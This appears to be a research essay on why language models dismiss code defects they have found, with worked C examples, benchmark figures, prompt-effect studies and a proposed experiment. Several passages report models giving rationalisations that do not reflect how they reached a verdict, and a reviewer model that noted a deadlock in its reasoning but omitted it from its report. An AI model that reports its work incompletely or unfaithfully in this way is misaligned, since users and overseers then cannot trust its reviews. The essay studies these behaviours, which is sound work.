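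Quantifier confusion has no counterpart in either scheme. Most of this confusion appeared in reasoning about termination, and the flaws that Hu and colleagues studied do not include endless loops. Lu and colleagues mention loop termination conditions, but only as one example of misread control flow. The same confusion could arise with a resource that a program must release, because the code is safe only if it releases the resource on every path. Under Hu and colleagues' scheme, a model that stopped after finding one path that releases the resource would probably count as having left its trace incomplete.

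Dismissal has no exact counterpart either. The closest is verdict inconsistency. In one example from Hu and colleagues, a model marks a use-after-free error as present and then concludes that the function is not vulnerable. But the mode also covers the reverse, where a model marks every property as satisfied and still reports a vulnerability. All six models they tested had inconsistencies of some kind in at least half of their records. That figure doesn't measure how often models dismiss real bugs, because the rate was about the same for safe functions (62%), which contain no real bug to dismiss, as for vulnerable ones (61%).

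A model can also dismiss a finding without contradicting itself. If it describes the bad write, states that such writes are harmless and answers "safe", its answer follows logically from a false premise. Hu and colleagues would more likely call this an external assumption, their term for an unsupported claim about how the surrounding code behaves. For instance, Claude Sonnet 5 cleared one Linux kernel function by asserting that its callers follow an accepted kernel convention and always pass it a valid argument.

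### Fourteen cases and 27%

Lu and colleagues mention 14 cases in which a model gave a matching explanation but the wrong verdict. In each case, the model flagged a repaired function as vulnerable, and its explanation fitted the account of the original flaw and its repair, so none of the 14 is a missed defect. A dismissed finding also pairs a correct description with a wrong verdict, but the scoring rules excluded such findings from the 14. The figure therefore can't be compared with the 292 dismissals in the C benchmark.

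| Code | Model's verdict | Model's explanation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Matches the real cause | True positive |
| Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Does not match | False negative |
| Vulnerable | Safe | Not graded | False negative |
| Repaired | Safe | Not graded | True negative |
| Repaired | Vulnerable | Does not match | False positive |
| Repaired | Vulnerable | Matches | True negative (the 14 cases) |

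When a model labels a vulnerable function safe, the scheme counts a false negative, whatever the explanation. A model that described the flaw correctly and then called it harmless would get the same score as one that noticed nothing. The 4,560 outputs could therefore include hundreds of dismissed findings without raising the count of 14.

Under the same rules, a vulnerable function counts as a false negative if the model flagged it for the wrong reason. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly flagged a function but blamed a call to `sprintf`. The bug was an out-of-bounds read caused by a `strncpy` call, which the model praised as good practice. Bayer and colleagues classified only wrong verdicts, so their five categories don't cover this kind of mistake.

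The denominators differ too. The 292 dismissals are 27% of the misses, but about 8% of the answers on violating programs and about 4% of the nearly 7,000 answers in the whole run. Lu and colleagues mention their 14 cases while discussing the 400 outputs they read by hand. They chose half of those outputs because the explanation matched and half because it did not, so dividing 14 by 400 would not show how common such cases are among unselected outputs. Dividing 14 by 4,560 would mix a count from the sample with the size of the full set.

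Someone relying on a model to check code may find it more useful to know how often the model dismisses a real defect it has found. In the run that Bayer and colleagues analysed, the models gave the right verdict on violating programs about 2,400 times. If they found the real defect each time, and if the judge's labels are right, they dismissed 292 of about 2,700 real defects they found, or 11%. The true rate is probably higher, because some of the right verdicts will have been based on the wrong defect. Lu and colleagues found faulty reasoning behind 30.3% of the correct verdicts in their own tests. If the same share of the correct "violated" verdicts on the C programs were based on the wrong defect, the models would have dismissed about 15% of the real defects they found.

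## How does a model explain away a bug it has found?

The judge in the C benchmark labelled 27% of the misses as dismissed findings, but Bayer and colleagues print only one clear example and one borderline one, both short enough to check line by line. Other published answers, mostly about security flaws, show more ways that models argue a defect does not count.

### One byte past the end of a structure

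Devstral 2's answer to a memory-safety task is a clear example. The version below shortens the program slightly by replacing eight integer fields with one array.

```c
#include <string.h>
struct stats {
    unsigned int counters[8];
    double ratio;
};
int main(void) {
    struct stats s;
    memset(&s, 0, 41);
    return 0;
}
```

The eight integers take up 32 bytes and the `double` takes up 8, so the structure occupies 40 bytes, numbered 0 to 39. The standard function `memset`, which fills memory with a repeated value, writes 41 bytes of zeros here, so the last zero lands on byte 40, outside the structure. The program takes no input and has no branches, so this happens on every run.

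Devstral 2 reasoned as follows:

1. The defect: the size given to `memset`, 41, is slightly larger than the structure's 40 bytes.
2. The excuse: the structure is a local variable and not a dynamically allocated block, so the extra byte is "still within the stack" and touching it "does not cause a segmentation fault".
3. The verdict: this is acceptable, so "OKAY".

The prompt defined a memory-safe program as one with no execution that contains an invalid pointer dereference. `memset` performs such a dereference when it writes outside the structure, so this defect alone makes the program unsafe. The model's excuse addresses whether the program will crash, which is a separate question. A segmentation fault occurs only when a program accesses memory that the operating system has not made available to it. Operating systems grant memory in pages, typically of 4,096 bytes or more, so a write can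 land far outside its object without causing a fault.

Devstral 2 was probably right that the program would not crash. Bayer and colleagues accept that the extra byte is likely to land on accessible stack memory. But the model wrongly treated the absence of a crash as evidence that the write was valid.

It also doesn't matter that the structure is a local variable, because the property covers both local variables and allocated blocks. IAR's commercial static analyser, a program that inspects code without running it, covers both too. Its rule *SEC-BUFFER-memset-overrun-pos* warns about `memset` calls that may run past their buffer, and IAR lists both the stack and the heap versions of the flaw under it. The rule is off by default, but IAR rates the problem's severity as high.

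The prompt may have encouraged the distinction. It followed the definition of the property with a reminder that the focus was on allocating and releasing memory, which a careless reader could take to mean that errors involving local variables don't count. But the definition lists valid dereferences and valid releases as separate conditions, and the reminder serves mainly to exclude reads of uninitialised memory. In the published excerpt, Devstral 2 cites the lack of a crash, not the reminder.

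### A countdown that never reaches zero

In the borderline example, Mistral Large 3 had to decide whether a program always terminates. The program amounts to this:

```c
unsigned int x = __VERIFIER_nondet_uint();
while (x != 0) {
    x = x - 2;
}
```

If `x` starts at 6, it goes to 4, 2 and 0, and the loop ends. If it starts at 5, it goes to 3 and 1, and the next subtraction wraps around to 4,294,967,295, the largest 32-bit unsigned integer, which C calls `UINT_MAX`.

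Mistral Large 3 went through these steps:

1. It said that an odd `x` eventually becomes 1 and that the next subtraction wraps around, which is correct.
2. It gave the result of that subtraction as `UINT_MAX - 1`. The correct result is `UINT_MAX`.
3. It said that the wraparound was "not a problem for termination", because "subtracting 2 repeatedly from an odd number will eventually reach 0". This is false.
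4. It answered "OKAY".

If `x` starts odd, it can never reach 0. Unsigned arithmetic in C works modulo 2^32, so each pass through the loop subtracts 2 and, if the result would be negative, adds 2^32. Both 2 and 2^32 are even, so `x` stays odd and can't become 0.

After 1, the value instead wraps around to 4,294,967,295, then falls by 2 at a time until it reaches 1 again. This cycle contains all 2,147,483,648 odd values, so half of the possible inputs make the program run forever. Any even input ends the loop after `x / 2` subtractions.

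The proof relies on `x` being unsigned. C guarantees wraparound only for unsigned integers (*Lecture on Overflows*, a university lecture). A compiler may do anything when a signed integer overflows.

The model's second step gives 1 − 2 as `UINT_MAX - 1`, which would be correct if 32-bit integers wrapped at 2^32 − 1 instead of 2^32. This slip could have led to the wrong verdict by itself, because 2^32 − 1 is odd, and with an odd wrapping point every run of the loop would end. For example, if integers wrapped at 7, the loop would go from 1 to 6, 4, 2 and 0, and then stop. If they wrapped at 8, which is even like 2^32, it would repeat 7, 5, 3 and 1 without end.

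But Mistral Large 3 then gave a different reason, based on `UINT_MAX` being odd. That reason fails even without wraparound, since counting down from 5 in twos gives 3, 1 and −1, which skips 0. The answer contains two inconsistent errors, and the excerpt does not show which of them led the model to its conclusion.

### Dismissal or plain wrong reasoning?

Mistral Large 3's answer reads like a dismissal because the model describes something alarming and then says that it is not a problem. One way to classify such an answer is to delete the excuse and check whether the rest proves a violation. Without the excuse, Devstral 2's answer still describes a 41-byte write to a 40-byte object, which violates the property. Mistral Large 3's answer describes an unsigned number that wraps around, which doesn't prove a violation because C allows wraparound and a loop can still end despite it.

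A countdown in threes also wraps around from most starting values, but it always reaches 0 eventually because 3 and 2^32 have no common factor. Knowing that a countdown wraps around is therefore not enough to tell whether it stops.

By this test, Mistral Large 3 found how the bug works but not the bug itself, so "incorrect reasoning" seems the better label. Bayer and colleagues do not say which label their judge gave this answer. Mistral Large 3 was considering the right property but made an arithmetic mistake, whereas Devstral 2 applied the wrong test, though its arithmetic was correct.

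In another termination task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 simply reasoned wrongly. The loop runs while two integers, `i` and `j`, are both positive. If `i` is smaller, the loop swaps them. If `i` is larger, it sets `j` equal to `i`, and if they are equal, it reduces `i` by 1. Sonnet 4.5 argued that `i` keeps falling and must eventually reach 0. But starting from `i` = 4 and `j` = 5, the pair goes to (5, 4), then (5, 5), and then back to (4, 5), so the loop never ends. In the published excerpt, Sonnet 4.5 never mentions a run that fails to end, so it isn't explaining away a bug it has found.

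A model can also dismiss a real vulnerability by making a wrong claim about arithmetic. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort tested eight models on a 27-year-old bug in the operating system OpenBSD. The bug is in how OpenBSD handles selective acknowledgements, the messages a computer sends to report which pieces of data have arrived. Data on the connection carries 32-bit sequence numbers, which wrap around. The code uses the sign of the difference between two numbers to decide which comes first. This method fails when the numbers are about 2^31 apart, because each can then appear to come before the other.

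Because 32-bit arithmetic can wrap around, an attacker can choose a number that passes checks that should contradict each other. The code then deletes every entry in a list and writes through a null pointer, which points to no valid memory. According to Fort's grading, DeepSeek R1 identified the null pointer but actively dismissed the wraparound, without which the write seems unreachable. This is closer to a dismissed finding than Mistral Large 3's answer, although both mistakes concerned 32-bit arithmetic.

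An answer that calls code safe is a dismissal only if the model found the bug first. In the same test, Qwen3 32B wrote "The code is robust to such scenarios", but it got no credit in Fort's grading for identifying any part of the bug. Fort works for AISLE, which has its own system for finding vulnerabilities. Each model received the relevant code in isolation and answered in a single call, so the answers are useful as examples but don't show how often models dismiss bugs when they have to search for them.

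### A convention that the code does not contain

Two answers that Hu and colleagues report from Claude Sonnet 5 both concern `disk_seqf_stop`, a Linux kernel function from a collection of use-after-free flaws.

In one free-form explanation, Sonnet 5 declared the code safe. It reasoned that "the stop callback is always called with a valid seqf" (`seqf` is an argument to the function) and described this as "an accepted kernel convention". The model had only part of the project, and nothing in that part established the convention.

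Even if the convention were genuine, it might not have ruled out a use-after-free error, because a valid structure can contain a pointer to memory that the program has already released. The model would have had to track that memory as well as the argument. Hu and colleagues cite the answer for its unsupported premise and do not say whether the code was the vulnerable or the repaired version. If it was the repaired version, Sonnet 5 reached the right verdict for a reason it could not support.

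Unsupported premises of this kind were common. Two security experts examined four models' explanations for the 64 use-after-free pairs and found claims about other functions or project conventions that could not be confirmed from the supplied code. Such claims appeared in 19% of GPT-5.5's answers, 22% of Gemma-4-26b's, 28% of GPT-5.6-sol's and 34% of Sonnet 5's.

Models also use outside knowledge to support false alarms. Sonnet 5 flagged both versions of another function, `kvm_ioctl_create_device`, and cited a published vulnerability that Hu and colleagues describe as a different kind of defect. It cited outside knowledge in 44% of its answers, and 61% of those claims were wrong, so an appeal to convention or precedent is weak evidence for either verdict until someone checks it.

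Training models to explain their verdicts does not remove the problem. In *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained five models on worked explanations of vulnerable and repaired code. The models still often made up behaviour for the programming interfaces that the code used.

In the second answer about `disk_seqf_stop`, Sonnet 5 had to fill in a structured record instead of writing freely. It recorded that the pointer `iter` was null and that the next step dereferenced it, then marked the null-dereference check as satisfied. Hu and colleagues' software found the conflict by comparing the entries. A language model that judged the record as a whole found no errors and wrote that the analysis "correctly describes the bug".

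At least one of the three entries must be wrong, but the contradiction does not show which. If `iter` could not be null at that point, Sonnet 5 made a mistake in its record but was right to mark the check as satisfied. In any case, the known flaw in the function is a use-after-free, not a null-pointer dereference. The example shows that a model can write down a dangerous step and fail to connect it with its conclusion, but it does not prove that the model missed a real bug.

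### Four kinds of excuse

The examples suggest four ways a model can set aside a bug it has described. The last is only loosely an excuse, because the model gives no argument.

| Excuse | What the model argues | Example | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless in practice | The bad step happens but does no damage | Devstral 2 on the 41-byte write | Whether the property mentions damage at all |
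| Repaired later | The bad state arises, but later steps correct it | Mistral Large 3 on the countdown | Whether every run from that state reaches the repair |
| Prevented by unseen code | Other code stops the bad state from arising | Sonnet 5 on the kernel convention | Whether that code exists and rules out the defect |
| Contradicted without comment | Nothing; the conclusion ignores the finding | Sonnet 5 on the null pointer | Which of the conflicting statements is wrong |

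These categories come from a handful of published answers, and nobody has counted how many of the 292 dismissals fit each one. Bayer and colleagues say only that models often appealed to practical behaviour when they dismissed memory-safety violations and data races. The categories also don't cover every dismissal. For example, DeepSeek R1's claim about wraparound fits none of them because it rests on code the model could see.

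Human programmers make similar excuses. In a forum post, Dietrich quotes replies that programmers gave to Coverity, a company that sells a static analyser. One programmer defended using memory after releasing it by saying that "there is no malloc call between the free and use", meaning that nothing would have claimed the memory in the meantime, so the use was harmless in practice. Another defended a write to `p[4]` in a four-element array by saying that "ANSI lets you write 1 past the end of the array". The C standard lets a program compute the address just past the end of an array, but not write there. The four excuses in the table don't include misremembering a rule like this.

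Whether "repaired later" is a valid explanation depends on the property being checked. A program that must release a file before it ends can hold the file open until then, provided that every path releases it. But no later step can undo an out-of-bounds write, a signed overflow or a call to the error function, because the run has already broken the rule.

A later repair can be enough only if it runs on every path. Claude Code missed the leak in ImageMagick because the code it relied on to release the resource did not run on every path.

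Models can also contradict their own findings while writing code. *SecReason* (2026) describes how Qwen3.6-35B-A3B wrote code to build a web address from a trusted domain and a user-supplied prefix. While planning, the model considered prefixes with invalid characters. It then drafted a check that rejected only slashes and empty prefixes, judged it sufficient on review, and delivered the code unchanged.

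That check would let an attacker make the server send a request to a destination the attacker chooses. For example, the prefix `evil.example?` contains no slash, but a question mark ends the part of a web address that names the server. The request would go to `evil.example`, and the trusted domain would become part of the text after the question mark. The model didn't have to give a verdict in this task, so this isn't a miss in the sense used for the C benchmark, but the model approved a check that didn't cover all the concerns it had listed.

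### When is a dismissal sound engineering judgement?

Code reviewers have to dismiss many suspected bugs, often rightly. Fort gave more than 25 models a short Java program that appears to put a user's text into a database query, which would let an attacker alter the query. The program stores the user's text between two constants in a list, removes the first item, and then reads the item at position 1, counting from 0. That item is now the second constant, so the user's text never reaches the query.

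OpenAI's o3 correctly judged the code safe but warned about its weakness: "Safe by accident; one refactor and you are vulnerable." Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost track of the list and wrongly concluded that the program would use the user's text. A model that never dismissed a suspicion would raise a false alarm on code like this.

A model may also have good reason to make assumptions about code it hasn't seen. *When is LLM-Based Program Reasoning Correct?* (2026) argues that a claim about a fragment of code can be right or wrong depending on the code around it. One example is a report about the data-transfer tool curl, in which a model warned that a call to `strcpy`, a function that copies text, could overflow a buffer. The warning would be right for some versions of the omitted code and wrong for others. The paper suggests that the most natural reading assumes the omitted code does what its designers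 intended.

On this view, Sonnet 5 could reasonably assume that kernel code follows kernel conventions, but it still needed a real convention strong enough to exclude the flaw. Its answer would also have been more useful if it had stated the assumption as a condition. *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* (2025) shows the difference with a function that reads characters from a string, starting at a given position. The read is out of bounds if that position is greater than or equal to the string's length.

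In several runs, Google's Gemini declared the read safe based on the wrong assumption that a length check always comes before it. A correct answer was that the read is safe "as long as `start` is a valid starting index", which gives the reader a specific condition to verify in the calling code.

None of this justifies Devstral 2's answer. The `memset` program was complete, so no unseen caller could make the write valid, and the bug the model had found was real. The model was also given an exact property to check and told to ignore any other problems, so only the listed violations counted, even if they did no damage.

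A model that replaced the rules with its own sense of practical risk would wrongly approve the extra byte. It would also wrongly reject programs for not checking the result of `malloc`, which never fails under the rules.

It is also hard to establish from source code alone that a stray access is harmless. The effect of Devstral 2's extra byte depends on what the compiler places after the structure, which can change with the compiler, its settings or a later edit. The Daily WTF's *Feeling Free* describes a program that releases six items from a four-item array and does not crash, because a two-item array happens to come next in memory. If someone later put a different field between the two arrays, the unchanged loop could try to release something it should not.

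A reviewer deciding what to repair first may reasonably give a one-byte overrun low priority. Devstral 2 could have reported that the write violates the property but probably does no damage, and then correctly ended with "Final answer: ERROR". Because it ended with "OKAY", anyone who reads only the verdict will not learn that the program writes outside the structure.

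## Why would a model dismiss its own finding?

The judge in the C benchmark labelled 292 misses as dismissed findings, but the label does not show why the models dismissed bugs they had described. Four explanations are plausible, and more than one may apply to the same answer.

| Explanation | How it would lead to a dismissal | What we should then see |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong standard | The model asks whether the bug would cause trouble in practice, not whether it breaks the stated property | A fuller statement of the rule prevents dismissals |
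| Presumption that code works | The model expects the program to be correct and doubts its own finding | Dismissals become rarer once the model knows the program is faulty |
| False-alarm avoidance | The model treats a false alarm as worse than a miss | Dismissals become more common when the prompt warns about false alarms |
| Verdict first | The model settles on "holds" early and writes reasons to fit | Refuting one excuse leads to another excuse and the same verdict |

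A model is less likely to answer "violated" if it presumes that code works, which lowers its estimate of the probability of a fault, or if it tries to avoid false alarms, which raises the probability it requires. Suppose a model expects one program in five to be faulty, then finds evidence that is ten times as likely to appear in a faulty program as in a sound one. The odds of a fault rise from 1:4 to 10:4, a probability of about 71%. If false alarms and misses are equally bad, the model should answer "violated". If a false alarm is three times as bad as a miss, the probability would have to exceed 75%, so the model should answer "holds". Even if the two errors are equally bad, it should answer "holds" if it initially expected only one program in twenty to be faulty, because the same evidence would then raise the probability to only 34%.

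This reasoning applies only when the model is unsure. Devstral 2 expressed no doubt that its program wrote 41 bytes into a 40-byte structure, so neither a low expectation of bugs nor serious harm from false alarms would justify its verdict. Using the wrong standard explains that verdict much better.

### Did the prompt make the rule clear?

A model could also dismiss a bug because it doesn't know the rule. The memory-safety prompt that Bayer and colleagues used forbids any "invalid pointer dereference" without defining "invalid". A C programmer would know that a write outside an object counts, and the models were trained on a great deal of text about C, but the prompt leaves them to infer it.

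The prompt spells out what counts as an overflow and as a data race, but it doesn't define a memory safety violation. Even so, models dismissed overflows and data races almost as often as memory safety violations. If the missing definition were the main problem, the difference should be larger.

A model can have learned a rule and still apply a different one. The differences between properties give this explanation some support. It is easier to argue that a stray byte or a rare ordering of threads will do no harm than that a program is allowed to call its error function or run forever, and dismissals were less common on reachability and termination. But those two properties still account for about a quarter of all dismissals, and the argument that a bug is harmless in practice is unlikely to explain most of those.

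The prompt may also have encouraged the everyday standard. For every property, it includes the instruction to "verify that this code would run correctly", and a program with a one-byte overrun usually does run correctly in the ordinary sense. The instruction to answer "OKAY" despite other problems may have had a similar effect, because a model could count a minor violation among those problems. Bayer and colleagues used only one wording for each property, so we can't tell from their results how many dismissals either phrase caused.

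### Telling the model that there is a bug

If models dismiss bugs because they assume that code works, telling them that a program is faulty should help. *VIBEPASS* (Bansal, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 173 faulty solutions to competitive programming problems. Each solution passed between 10% and 90% of the official tests, so the faults were not obvious.

In the "bug-aware" condition, the prompt included the fact that the solution had a bug and asked for a test that would expose it, with a valid input and the correct output. In the "bug-discovery" condition, the model first had to decide whether the solution was correct, and wrote a test only if it decided the solution was wrong. The models produced a working test for 61.3% of the solutions in the first condition and 49.9% in the second.

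The benefit of knowing about the bug varied widely between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 48.0% to 68.8%, Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 75.1% to 79.8%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained less than one percentage point.

When the models had to judge for themselves, they wrongly approved about 29% of the solutions. In the bug-aware condition, they exposed the bug in only a third of those (33.6%, averaged over the models). A presumption that code works can't fully explain the other two-thirds, because the models failed to pin down the bug even when they knew it was there.

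Such a presumption does not account for all of the remaining third either. Knowing that a bug exists also gives a model a reason to keep searching. A second attempt can also succeed by luck, since even among bugs that the models had recognised, the two conditions agreed on success or failure only 83% of the time. Bansal and colleagues did not separate bugs that a model overlooked from bugs that it described and dismissed, so their result concerns misses in general.

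Newer models show little sign of a fixed presumption that code works, at least on short programs. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) repeated Jin and Chen's tests with six models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. When asked only for a verdict, the models approved 1.0% of the buggy programs and rejected 3.7% of the correct ones. A strong presumption should make the first rate higher than the second. A weaker one could still exist, since a clear bug in a short program may be enough to overcome it.

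Farrag's results also indicate that some of the false alarms Jin and Chen counted were probably real bugs. The code Jin and Chen released for checking MBPP programs never ran the tests' assertions, which compare actual with expected results, and some programs labelled correct were faulty. When the prompt asked for an explanation and a fix, Farrag's models rejected 20.3% of the "correct" programs with the original scoring but 5.9% on an audited set with corrected labels.

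### Telling the model who wrote the code, or that it is safe

Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, kept the code fixed and varied a sentence or two of the prompt. They tested eight models on 435 vulnerable C and C++ functions from PrimeVul and the 435 repaired versions. The table shows the results for three of the models. Each cell gives the percentage of vulnerable functions the model flagged, then the percentage of repaired functions it flagged.

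| Added to the prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73 / 63 | 90 / 86 | 33 / 28 |
| An automated analysis marked the code safe | 61 / 51 | 90 / 89 | 20 / 18 |
| An automated analysis marked the code vulnerable | 89 / 84 | 81 / 78 | 46 / 39 |
| A principal security engineer wrote the code | 83 / 80 | 94 / 90 | 19 / 17 |
| A new junior developer wrote the code | 82 / 78 | 90 / 84 | 36 / 33 |
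| Recognising safe code avoids delays from false alarms | 53 / 49 | 69 / 67 | 21 / 17 |
| Missing vulnerable code can lead to a breach | 67 / 67 | 91 / 89 | 40 / 40 |

DeepSeek V3.1 behaved as if reassurance strengthened a presumption that the code works. It flagged fewer functions when the prompt named an expert author or mentioned a clean scan. Sonnet 4.6 also flagged fewer after a clean scan, but it flagged more when the prompt named any author, senior or junior. GPT-5.2 flagged more of the code attributed to the security engineer and less of the code that an earlier analysis had marked vulnerable. Reassurance affects verdicts, but it does not always make a model flag less code.

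In every row, the two numbers for a model are close. Across all the models and conditions, when the share of vulnerable functions flagged changed, the share of repaired functions flagged changed by almost the same amount. The extra sentences changed how often models answered "vulnerable" but did not help them tell vulnerable code from repaired code.

Sonnet 4.6 flagged vulnerable functions when it had no earlier scan result, but approved the same functions after a clean scan. They were still vulnerable, though a reviewer can reasonably give some weight to an earlier scan. The effect may depend on the wording or the task. Farrag cites a 2026 study by Zhan and colleagues in which telling two model judges that all tests had passed did not significantly affect their judgements.

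Models can also be more lenient towards code they wrote themselves. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026), models wrote patches for real software issues and then rated whether the patches were correct. Telling a model that it had written a patch changed its ratings little, but the patch's position in the conversation mattered more. When the patch appeared in a user message in a new conversation, models rated a patch that passed its tests above a failing one about 99% of the time. That figure fell to 92% when the patch appeared in the model's own previous turn, and to 89% when the model wrote and rated it in a single response. The drop came mainly from higher ratings for faulty patches.

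This can't directly explain the dismissals in the C benchmark, because the models had not written those programs. But they had written the earlier steps of their own analysis. A similar leniency towards those steps could make it hard for them to reverse an early impression that the code is safe, though this is speculative.

### Warning the model about false alarms

A warning about false alarms had the largest and most consistent effect in the experiments by Shahriar and colleagues. They told the models that "correctly identifying safe code keeps the development pipeline running smoothly" and prevents delays from false alarms. All eight models then flagged fewer of the vulnerable functions, with an average drop of 25 percentage points. A warning that a missed vulnerability could lead to a breach made almost no difference on average compared with the neutral prompt.

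A single sentence in the prompt can therefore make models reluctant to report bugs. They don't seem to be reluctant by default, at least in security reviews, since GPT-5.2 flagged 86% of the repaired functions under the neutral prompt. How hard a model tries to avoid false alarms probably depends heavily on its instructions.

The description of the task also affected how often models flagged vulnerable functions. Compared with the neutral prompt, asking models to verify that code followed secure coding guidelines lowered the share they flagged by 3.5 points on average. Asking them to identify potential violations of the same guidelines raised it by 16 points. The C benchmark also asks models to "verify" that code runs correctly, so they might catch more bugs if asked to look for a violation, though probably with more false alarms.

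These experiments can't show a model dropping a bug it had already described, because each model had to give its verdict before its explanation, which was limited to ten words. Caridad (2026), in *Models are worse at reviewing their own code*, gives an example from a deployed tool that comes closer. While reasoning about a code change, GPT-5.5 named two "key issues", one of them a deadlock, in which concurrent operations block each other permanently. The published review mentioned only the other issue. When Caridad added an instruction to be thorough, the model reported both.

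GPT-5.5 was instructed to report only what the code's author would want to fix, and the published excerpt contains no argument that the deadlock was harmless. The model may well have been avoiding a false alarm, but it may instead have judged the deadlock too unimportant to report. Caridad works for Greptile, which sells AI code review, and chose this example from a larger set, so we can't infer from it how often this happens. Only one run is shown under each instruction, so chance could also explain the difference between them.

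### Recognising a flaw without reporting it

Researchers noticed well before these studies that models can recognise more flaws than they report. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI compared how well models could judge an answer with how well they could write a useful criticism of it, using text summarisation as the main task. They concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge they cannot or do not express in their critiques.

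A more recent experiment, *The Bug That Shipped*, suggests a similar gap for code. It circulates in reposts that credit it to the pseudonymous @KatanaLarp (2026). Five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, wrote code for ten situations that often cause failures in production, then reviewed it. In open-ended reviews, the models caught the failures that depend on deployment 13% of the time. When asked a targeted question about the same code, they explained the failure every time.

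In one case, a model wrote a function that exported a database table by loading the entire table into memory, but the review praised the code for processing the rows one at a time. When asked what would happen with 500 million rows, the model calculated that the program would need about 500 GB of memory and recommended a fix.

The 13% and 100% don't fairly measure how much the models knew during the open-ended review, because a question such as "What happens if 1,000 clients hit this simultaneously?" gives away much of the answer. The article also reports no tests of the targeted questions on code without the flaw, so we don't know how often the models would have described a failure that couldn't happen. The models reviewed their code in the same session they wrote it in, so the leniency that Khullar and colleagues measured may have lowered the 13%.

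Dismissing a bug is a different failure from not mentioning it. In the database example, the model could work out the problem but didn't mention it until asked. Devstral 2 had already written down the sizes of the structure and the write, so a targeted question would have added little. It failed because it didn't base its verdict on those sizes.

### Does the written reason cause the verdict?

When a model dismisses a bug it has found, the reason it gives may not be why it reached that verdict. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin and colleagues asked models pairs of questions such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Models sometimes gave the same answer to both and supported each with a plausible argument. The two answers contradict each other, so at least one of the arguments must be wrong. A consistent preference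 for "yes" or "no" suggests that the model settled on the answer before producing the argument. Arcuschin and colleagues call this post-hoc rationalisation, and found it in 13% of the question pairs for GPT-4o mini but only 0.04% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 with thinking mode on.

Their questions were about facts, not code. Experiments by Shahriar and colleagues show a similar pattern in code. GPT-5.2 called nine vulnerable functions safe under the neutral prompt but flagged them when the prompt attributed the code to a security expert. It identified the real flaw in only two of the nine and was partly right about two more. For the other five, it gave a clearly wrong reason. In one of these, it said under the neutral prompt that the code used "pointers to stable elements", then warned under the expert prompt that the same code had a "potential dangling pointer", a pointer to memory that is no longer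 valid. The real flaw was unrelated.

In that experiment, however, the required format put the verdict before the explanation, while models in the C benchmark reasoned first and gave their verdict at the end. A model in the benchmark could still settle on "OKAY" long before writing it, but the format doesn't force it to.

Hu and colleagues provide indirect evidence from longer analyses. At each of the six stages of analysis they checked, models made reasoning errors about as often when their verdicts were right as when they were wrong. If the verdicts depended closely on the reasoning, we would expect more errors when the verdicts were wrong. The link might still be close if many of the errors concerned details that didn't affect the verdict.

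Farrag found a much closer match on short programs. When models correctly rejected a buggy program, other models acting as judges found that 99.5% of the explanations identified the actual defect. But a model can also give a correct explanation for a verdict it had already reached, and reviews that reject a program can't show why other reviews dismiss a bug.

The verdict-first explanation therefore remains untested for dismissed bugs. The evidence shows that models can produce reasons to fit a verdict, but it doesn't show whether Devstral 2 answered "OKAY" because it had judged the extra byte harmless, or called the byte harmless to fit that answer.

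### An experiment to separate the explanations

Researchers could test this by making a model finish the same answer many times from different points:

1. In each dismissed answer, mark the sentence that first describes the defect and the sentence that gives the excuse.
2. Cut the answer just before the defect, just after it and just after the excuse. From each cut, have the same model complete the answer 100 times with some randomness, and record how many completions end in "OKAY".
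3. Return to the cut just after the defect and add one sentence before the model continues. One version states the rule, for example that a write outside the object breaks the property whether or not the program crashes. Another states that the program contains a violation, and a third that a miss is worse than a false alarm.
4. Add the same kinds of sentence to answers about sound programs in which the model raised a suspicion and rightly rejected it. This would show whether a sentence helps the model judge its finding or merely makes it answer "ERROR" more often.

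Suppose 90% of the completions end in "OKAY" when the model's output is cut before it describes the defect. If the share falls to 40% when the cut comes after the description, and rises to 95% when it comes after the excuse, the excuse is largely responsible for the verdict. If the share stays near 90% at all three cuts, describing the bug made little difference to the verdict.

A steady 90% would not prove that the verdict came first, because a model with the wrong standard might also call the extra byte harmless almost every time. With the added rule, a model that had misapplied the standard should switch to "ERROR", while one that had started from its verdict should give another reason to dismiss the bug. If the rule made no difference but the statement that a violation exists did, it would be more likely that the model had presumed the code works. If only the sentence about costs changed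 the answer, that would suggest the model was avoiding false alarms.

With 100 completions, the margin of error for a single answer is up to about ten percentage points, which is small enough to detect changes of this size. The method requires a model that can continue a partly written answer. The six weakest models in the C benchmark have downloadable weights, so researchers could run the experiment on them without the developers' help.

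## Why do models overlook the input or path that triggers a bug?

In most of the misses in the C benchmark, the model failed to notice the bug, rather than noticing it and then dismissing it. Overlooked cases and incorrect reasoning together accounted for 64% of the misses. A model that overlooks a case never examines the run that goes wrong, but incorrect reasoning can also lead a model to examine that run and still get its outcome wrong.

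### A search that runs past the end of its array

One memory-safety task fills an array with arbitrary values and then searches it for the first zero. The version below uses `while` loops and leaves out a final assertion, but reads the same elements in the same order.

```c
#define N 1024
extern int __VERIFIER_nondet_int(void);
int main(void) {
    int A[N];
    int i = 0;
    while (i < N) {
        A[i] = __VERIFIER_nondet_int();
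        i++;
    }
    i = 0;
    while (A[i] != 0) {
        if (i >= N) break;
        i++;
    }
    return 0;
}
```

The array's elements have the numbers 0 to 1023. If any of them is zero, the second loop stops there and every read stays inside the array. If none is zero, the loop goes wrong as follows:

1. When `i` is 1023, the loop reads `A[1023]`, finds that it isn't zero, and runs the check `i >= N`, which is false.
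2. The loop raises `i` to 1024.
3. The loop condition reads `A[1024]`, which lies outside the array and breaks the property.
4. If the value there happens not to be zero, the check finally succeeds and the loop stops.

The check can only stop the loop after the bad read. Writing the loop condition as `i < N && A[i] != 0` would fix the program, because C evaluates the left side first and skips the right side if the left is false.

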